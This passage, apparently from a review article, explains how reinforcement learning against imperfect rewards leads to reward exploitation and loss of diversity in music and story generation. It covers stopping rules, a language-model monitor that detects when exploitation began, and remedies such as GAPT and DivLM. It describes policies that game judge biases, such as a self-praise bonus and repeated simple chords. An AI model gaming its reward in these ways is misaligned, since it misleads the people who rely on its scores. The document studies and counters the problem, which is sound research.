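Stopping training early limits the damage from all of these faults, but only if someone can tell when to stop. Lyu and colleagues cite 2022 work by Joar Skalse and others for the general point that optimising a proxy can raise it while the true objective falls. This can happen even if the proxy ranks every pair of outputs correctly. For example, suppose three stories have true qualities of 10, 9 and 0, and a judge scores them 10, 1 and 0. A policy that always writes the second story has an average quality of 9 and an average score of 1. If it switches to writing the first and third equally often, its average score rises to 5 and its average quality falls to 5.

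The best policy under a KL penalty would not make that switch, because it always increases the probability of a higher-scoring story relative to a lower-scoring one. For such policies, there is a simple rule for when quality stops improving. If $\lambda = 1/\beta$ measures how strongly the reward counts against the penalty, then

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}] = \mathrm{Cov}(r_{\text{true}}, J),$$

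where the covariance is measured on the current policy's outputs for one prompt. It is positive if better outputs tend to get higher scores, and negative if they tend to get lower ones. Pushing harder on the reward therefore improves quality as long as the judge still tends to prefer the better of the outputs that the policy writes *now*. How well the judge did on the original model's outputs no longer matters.

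With the bias formula, and noise that is unrelated to quality, the covariance becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_{\text{true}}, J) = \mathrm{Var}(r_{\text{true}}) + \mathrm{Cov}(r_{\text{true}}, B).$$

The first term, the variance in quality among the outputs, may be large enough early in training to outweigh a bias towards worse outputs. Once training has made the outputs more similar in quality, the same bias can turn the total negative. In the table of four stories, the variance is 1.25 and the covariance with the bias is −0.375, so optimizing harder for the reward would still raise average quality at first, despite the strong reinforcement of story C.

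Researchers could apply the rule by regularly asking new readers to rank a sample of stories and comparing their rankings with the judge's. The warning would be rough, because real training only approximates the ideal policy, and expensive, because a reliable comparison needs many ratings. Using a second language model as the check is cheaper but can mislead. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model trained on instructions with a bonus for self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general test with a language model as evaluator, while the one trained on the rubric alone scored 8.5. On the instruction test, the model trained with the bonus scored lower, at 23.7 compared with 33.3. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard evaluator shared some of the preferences that the policy had learned to exploit.

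They also built a program to find the point at which exploitation began. It is a language model with analysis tools that reads the outputs and biased scores from training, without access to the separate rubric scores. In the six runs where exploitation occurred, its best version was off by 20 steps on average and 82 at worst. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. Because the program compares early outputs with late ones, it is better suited to choosing which saved version of a model to keep than to stopping a run before harm is done. None of these runs involved stories or music, where a gradual change of style may be harder to spot than a blessing.

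### When an incomplete reward still helps

An imperfect reward can still be useful. The melody rules that Jaques and colleagues used were incomplete and SMART's enjoyment scores were unreliable, yet listeners preferred the music the models produced after training.

In both cases the starting model had a common and obvious fault. When nearly two thirds of a model's notes belong to excessive repetitions, a melody with fewer such notes is very likely to be better, so the better melody usually scores higher under the rule. Once the fault is gone, the score becomes a less reliable guide to quality, because the remaining differences in quality concern things that the rule does not measure.

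Once a melody has no excessive repetition, its score can't improve any further under the repetition penalty. The logP reward for molecules had no such limit, because adding carbon to a chain kept raising it. A developer who wants to correct one known fault can copy the safer design by capping the reward at the level found in good human work.

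## Why outputs grow alike, and how that is limited

A cap keeps a model from exaggerating one feature, but the model may still write nearly the same piece every time. Most of the rewards described so far score each melody or story separately, so ten copies of an excellent tune earn as much as ten different excellent tunes.

### How a small difference in score becomes a large one

Training can eliminate good outputs even when the reward ranks everything correctly. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two melodies, and the reward function scores them 1.0 and 1.1. The best policy under a KL penalty then favours the second melody by odds of $e^{0.1/\beta}$ to 1. These odds are about 2.7 to 1 when $\beta = 0.1$, so the policy still produces both melodies, but about 22,000 to 1 when $\beta = 0.01$, so it almost never produces the first, even though listeners might not notice a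 difference of 0.1. This is consistent with the longer SMART runs, in which the piano pieces came to share the same notes in the same places.

If both melodies had scored 1.0, the best policy would have left them equally likely. This is another reason to cap the score, since all melodies above the cap tie. But without a KL penalty, training can still push the probabilities of tied outputs apart. Suppose a policy generates melody A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that A and B get a reward of 1 while C gets 0. The average reward is 0.9, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.1. But the policy samples A twice as often as B, so A gets twice as much reinforcement and its lead over B grows.

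Reinforcement learning doesn't narrow stories much if the reward has nothing to do with stories. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared several models trained from the same base model. One of them, RL-Zero, was trained without a reward for creative writing and kept about 100% of the base model's diversity on story prompts. It also won only about half of its quality comparisons, so it had gained little in quality.

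### Measuring how much outputs differ

Researchers can calculate the entropy of a property that has a limited number of values, such as how long each chord lasts. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives the number of equally common values that would have the same entropy. An entropy of 2.2 corresponds to about nine equally common chord lengths, and 1.35 to about four.

The Vendi Score extends this idea to whole pieces. A program converts $N$ pieces into embeddings, puts the cosine similarity of every pair into a table, divides the table by $N$ and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The score is

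$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

Identical pieces score 1, and $N$ completely unrelated pieces score $N$. Two pieces with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75.

Story researchers often measure diversity as the average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between the embeddings of stories in a set. Some embeddings mainly reflect subject, and others style. Another approach is to sort the stories into categories, such as genre and tone, and count how many categories appear in the set.

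These methods compare one story with another, but stories can also become more uniform internally. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured both effects by having four successive versions of OLMo, an open language model, continue the same human stories. For each continuation, they measured how far the subject moved from one sentence to the next, then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. The result is high for a story that stays on one subject and then changes abruptly.

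For continuations of stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's average was 8.0% below that of the human text. The gap grew to 15.1% after the model trained on example responses, and to about 22% after preference training and reinforcement learning. So about two thirds of the final gap existed before any training on preferences or rewards, although a change in how the researchers prompted the model may have contributed. The difference in style between continuations from the study's three collections was also over 90% smaller for the final model than for human writers.

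### ReaLchords and its safer chords

Repetition is easy to notice in live accompaniment, because the musician hears it while playing. Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, built a system that adds chords to a live melody and has to choose each chord before it receives the note the chord will accompany. They first trained a network to predict the chords in 38,000 melody and chord pairs. Well-composed songs offer little practice in recovering from mistakes, and after a wrong chord the network tended to continue its progression regardless of the melody.

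Reinforcement learning gave it that practice. The reward came from two kinds of model, neither of which needed human ratings:

- The *contrastive* model converts the melody and the chords into separate embeddings. It learns to make them similar if they come from the same song and dissimilar if they come from different songs. The reward is their cosine similarity.
- The *discriminative* model reads the melody and chords together and estimates the probability that they are a real pair instead of a random one.

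In separate runs, the contrastive reward helped harmony more, while the discriminative reward helped the chords line up with the notes. A second version, ReaLchords-M, added reward models that scored short fragments, so that one early mistake would not lower the score for everything after it. The KL penalty used a teacher network that was given the whole melody in advance, rather than the usual frozen copy of the policy. This pushed the policy to anticipate what was coming.

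Before reinforcement learning, the melody's note belonged to the current chord 37.0% of the time. This rose to 48.2% with ReaLchords and 54.3% with ReaLchords-M, compared with 70.9% in the real songs. Ten musicians made 192 comparisons and preferred both versions to the original network. But the entropy of chord lengths fell from 2.21 to 1.35 with ReaLchords, compared with 2.19 in the real songs. ReaLchords mostly held each chord for two or four beats, and Wu and colleagues described its progressions as "safer".

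Some of the similarity came from the teacher, whose own chord lengths had an entropy of 1.90. Training on the KL penalty without the reward models lowered the policy's entropy to 1.80. Rewarding high probability left even less variety. When the researchers tried to reproduce RL-Duet's approach, which uses other networks' probabilities as the reward, the policy just repeated one chord.

### A second reward from a discriminator

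Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, treated this narrowing as reward hacking, since the policy could score well by repeating simple chords that fitted the melody. Their method, GAPT, keeps the two kinds of reward model and adds a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the policy's chord sequences from real ones. If the discriminator gives a chord sequence $y$ a probability $D(y)$ of being real, the sequence earns an extra reward of

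$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\log\big(1 - D(y)\big).$$

This is about 0.1 when $D$ is 0.1, and about 2.3 when $D$ is 0.9. The total reward is $R_{\text{adv}}$ plus the score for fitting the melody and penalties for faults such as silence or playing the same chord more than four times in a row. GAPT also includes a small entropy bonus and a KL penalty.

A little algebra shows why this should restore variety. If a sequence has probability $p(y)$ in real music and $\pi(y)$ under the policy, the best possible discriminator outputs $p(y)/(p(y)+\pi(y))$. Substituting this into the formula gives

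$$R_{\text{adv}} = \log\Big(1 + \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\Big).$$

Suppose a certain chord progression makes up 1% of real music. If it also makes up 1% of the policy's output, its reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the policy uses it 20% of the time, the reward drops to about 0.05. Unlike a fixed reward, this one falls when the policy overuses an output. A trained discriminator only approximates the formula, but it can easily learn to recognise repetition of the same few chords.

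The discriminator receives the chords without the melody. Wu and colleagues also tried one that received both, but it restored less diversity, perhaps because it memorised particular pairings of melody and chords from the training songs. With the chords-only design, only the other reward models reward the policy for following the melody.

The two networks also have to learn at compatible speeds. If the discriminator gets too far ahead, it gives every generated sequence a probability near zero, and the policy has no way to tell which changes would help. Constant updates also keep changing the reward. GAPT therefore has two phases:

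1. During the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator trains once for every five policy updates.
2. During the remaining 800, it trains only if $R_{\text{adv}}$ has averaged more than 1.0 over the last three policy updates. A sequence earns 1.0 when the discriminator gives it about a 63% chance of being real. Otherwise the discriminator stays frozen while the policy catches up.

The discriminator trained 40 times in the first phase and only 27 times in the second.

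### Three tests of the accompanist

Wu and colleagues tested GAPT with fixed melodies, with a second network that improvised a melody in response to the chords, and with 12 experienced musicians. In the table, harmony is the percentage of time the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is the Vendi Score.

| System | Fixed melodies: harmony | Diversity | Melody network: harmony | Diversity | Musicians: harmony | Diversity |
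|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.8 | 29.5 | 65.0 | 18.1 | 44.8 | 12.5 |
| ReaLchords, retrained | 48.4 | 21.0 | 62.6 | 7.5 | 46.2 | 9.8 |
| GAPT without discriminator | 47.6 | 20.8 | 54.0 | 5.7 | – | – |
| GAPT | 49.7 | 26.6 | 64.8 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 11.8 |
| Real chords | 72.7 | 27.9 | – | – | – | – |

With fixed melodies, the discriminator restored about two thirds of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. When the researchers repeated training from three random starting points, diversity was again higher with the discriminator, averaging 25.5 (standard deviation 1.5) compared with 20.9 (1.1) without it. The gain in harmony was small enough to be due to chance. On melodies from a collection that the policy had not trained on, the discriminator raised diversity from 8.0 to 11.3, close to the 11.0 of the real chords. With a variant of GRPO in place of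 PPO, it raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6.

More diverse output is not always better. Before reinforcement learning, the network's output was more diverse than real music, but its chords often didn't fit the melody.

In the test with the melody network, GAPT did much better than the version without a discriminator, but the network trained without reinforcement learning scored highest on both measures. Wu and colleagues think this was because the melody network had learned to accommodate its partner, so the partner rarely needed to recover from mistakes.

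In the third test, each musician played with three systems without knowing which was which. The musicians performed a set melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. GAPT received the highest average ratings for matching the melody, adapting quickly and giving the player control. Its lead over ReaLchords was significant for adaptation speed and control ($p < 0.05$). One musician complained that ReaLchords "keeps giving me the same two chords".

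This is good evidence that musicians liked the complete system better, but it doesn't show how much the discriminator contributed. The retrained ReaLchords also had no entropy bonus and was trained on one collection of songs instead of three. The musicians did not try GAPT without the discriminator, which would have been the fairer comparison.

Wu and colleagues also concluded that a KL penalty was not enough to prevent the narrowing. The penalty in GAPT had a weight of only 0.001, and their published comparisons varied the reward weights but not the penalty's. A stronger penalty might have preserved more variety, though possibly with worse harmony.

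### Rewarding stories for being different

A more direct remedy is to make difference part of training. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues did this with DPO in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025), after early trials with PPO failed. They used Reddit stories in which several people had answered the same prompt, and treated stories with more upvotes as better. They calculated each story's *deviation*, its average embedding distance from the other stories for that prompt. Their method, diversified DPO (DDPO), weights each training pair by the deviation of the preferred story, so an unusual story that readers liked has more influence than a typical one they liked equally.

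Five of the researchers compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They judged DDPO's set more diverse than ordinary DPO's in 62% of comparisons, and DPO's more diverse in 26%. They said DDPO's set contained the best story 50% of the time, compared with 34% for DPO's, but this difference was not significant. They judged DDPO's set more diverse than GPT-4o's every time, and said it contained the best story 68% of the time, compared with 24% for GPT-4o's.

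The test of quality probably favoured DDPO, because a more varied set is more likely to contain one outstanding story, even if its average quality is no higher. The judges also read summaries, which can hide clumsy prose or a missing ending.

When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) retrained DDPO on their own data in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, only 1.7% of its stories were complete. The method seems sensitive to its training data, since Chung and colleagues had themselves found that quality fell when there were at most four stories per prompt. The most typical story for each prompt has a deviation of zero after rescaling, so when a prompt has few stories, many pairs have no influence on training. Setting a minimum deviation of 0.1 fixed the problem but lost some of the diversity.

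Solati Dehkordi and Lampos include diversity directly in a GRPO reward. Their method, DivLM, first trains a model on 18 million tokens of fiction to broaden what it can write. The model then writes ten stories for each prompt, and an LLM judge assigns each story one of nine genres, one of three styles and one of three tones. The judge's labels matched human labels 89.9% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

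A story earns more if its label is not overrepresented among the ten. An even division into three tones would be 3, 3 and 4, so a story whose tone appears $n$ times scores

$$S = 1 - \frac{\min(|n-3|,\,|n-4|)}{6},$$

apart from a small correction for uneven divisions. If eight stories are sombre, one is neutral and one is humorous, each sombre story scores 0.33 and the other two score 0.67. GRPO then makes humorous and neutral stories more likely. The reward also favours names that don't appear in the other stories.

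To discourage stories that are different but nonsensical, the reward includes three yes-or-no quality checks: whether the story follows the prompt, reaches an ending, and contains no commentary about itself. A story receives the diversity reward only if it passes at least two of these checks, and a badly malformed story scores −1.

The table compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Quality is the average pass rate on the three checks and a fourth check for coherence. Coverage is the average share of the available genres, styles and tones that appeared in each set of ten. Human readers rated sets of five stories from 1 to 5.

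| Training | Quality | Coverage | Embedding distance | Readers: quality | Readers: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 92.2% | 45.2% | 0.125 | – | – |
| Fiction training only | 74.2% | 55.7% | 0.174 | – | – |
| DQO | 98.3% | 44.7% | 0.135 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| DDPO | 53.4% | 61.7% | 0.236 | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DivLM without fiction training | 99.4% | 47.8% | 0.167 | – | – |
| DivLM with embedding distance as diversity reward | 95.9% | 49.1% | 0.230 | – | – |
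| DivLM | 99.0% | 67.2% | 0.226 | 4.02 | 3.87 |

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduces DQO, which trains for quality and diversity of meaning together. In this test, DQO improved quality but left coverage almost unchanged.

DivLM's high coverage is unsurprising, because the method trains on the same categories that coverage measures. The stronger evidence is that its embedding distance also rose, to 76% of the distance between human stories, and that readers noticed the difference. The study can't show whether DivLM's stories became better or worse to read, because its automatic quality checks are very basic and readers did not rate the original model's stories.

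### Comparing the remedies

A KL penalty preserves the reference model's tendencies, good and bad, so it can't add variety that the model lacks. In DivLM's experiments, for example, reinforcement learning with a diversity reward raised coverage by less than three percentage points when it started from the ordinary chat model, but by more than eleven when it started from the model with extra fiction training. The benefit also depended on how much of the chat model's original behaviour the researchers restored after the fiction training. If they restored too little, the policy could not stay above the quality threshold, and if they restored all of it, too little variety remained for the reward to reinforce.

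A discriminator can correct the starting model's habits, because it compares the policy with real music. But it also rewards resemblance to existing work. In the formula for an ideal discriminator, a progression that never occurs in the real examples earns $\log 1 = 0$, however good it sounds. Giving the discriminator more weight doesn't necessarily increase variety. Doubling its weight in GAPT lowered harmony from 49.7% to 45.6%, while diversity stayed about the same.

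A diversity reward doesn't tie outputs to existing work in this way, but it can reward differences that have no merit. DivLM's quality checks exclude the worst cases, but a pointless change of genre receives the same reward as an inspired one. Even when a prompt suits a sombre story, the reward is higher if some of the stories are humorous, as long as they pass the checks. The result also depends on how diversity is measured. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos rewarded embedding distance instead of their categories, the distance rose but the balance of styles became worse than in the original model.

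Such a reward also leaves out any kind of variety its designers did not list. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined two kinds, a story's emotional arc and its opening. Both became more uniform even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity, and the usual measures of wording and embedding distance had not revealed this change.
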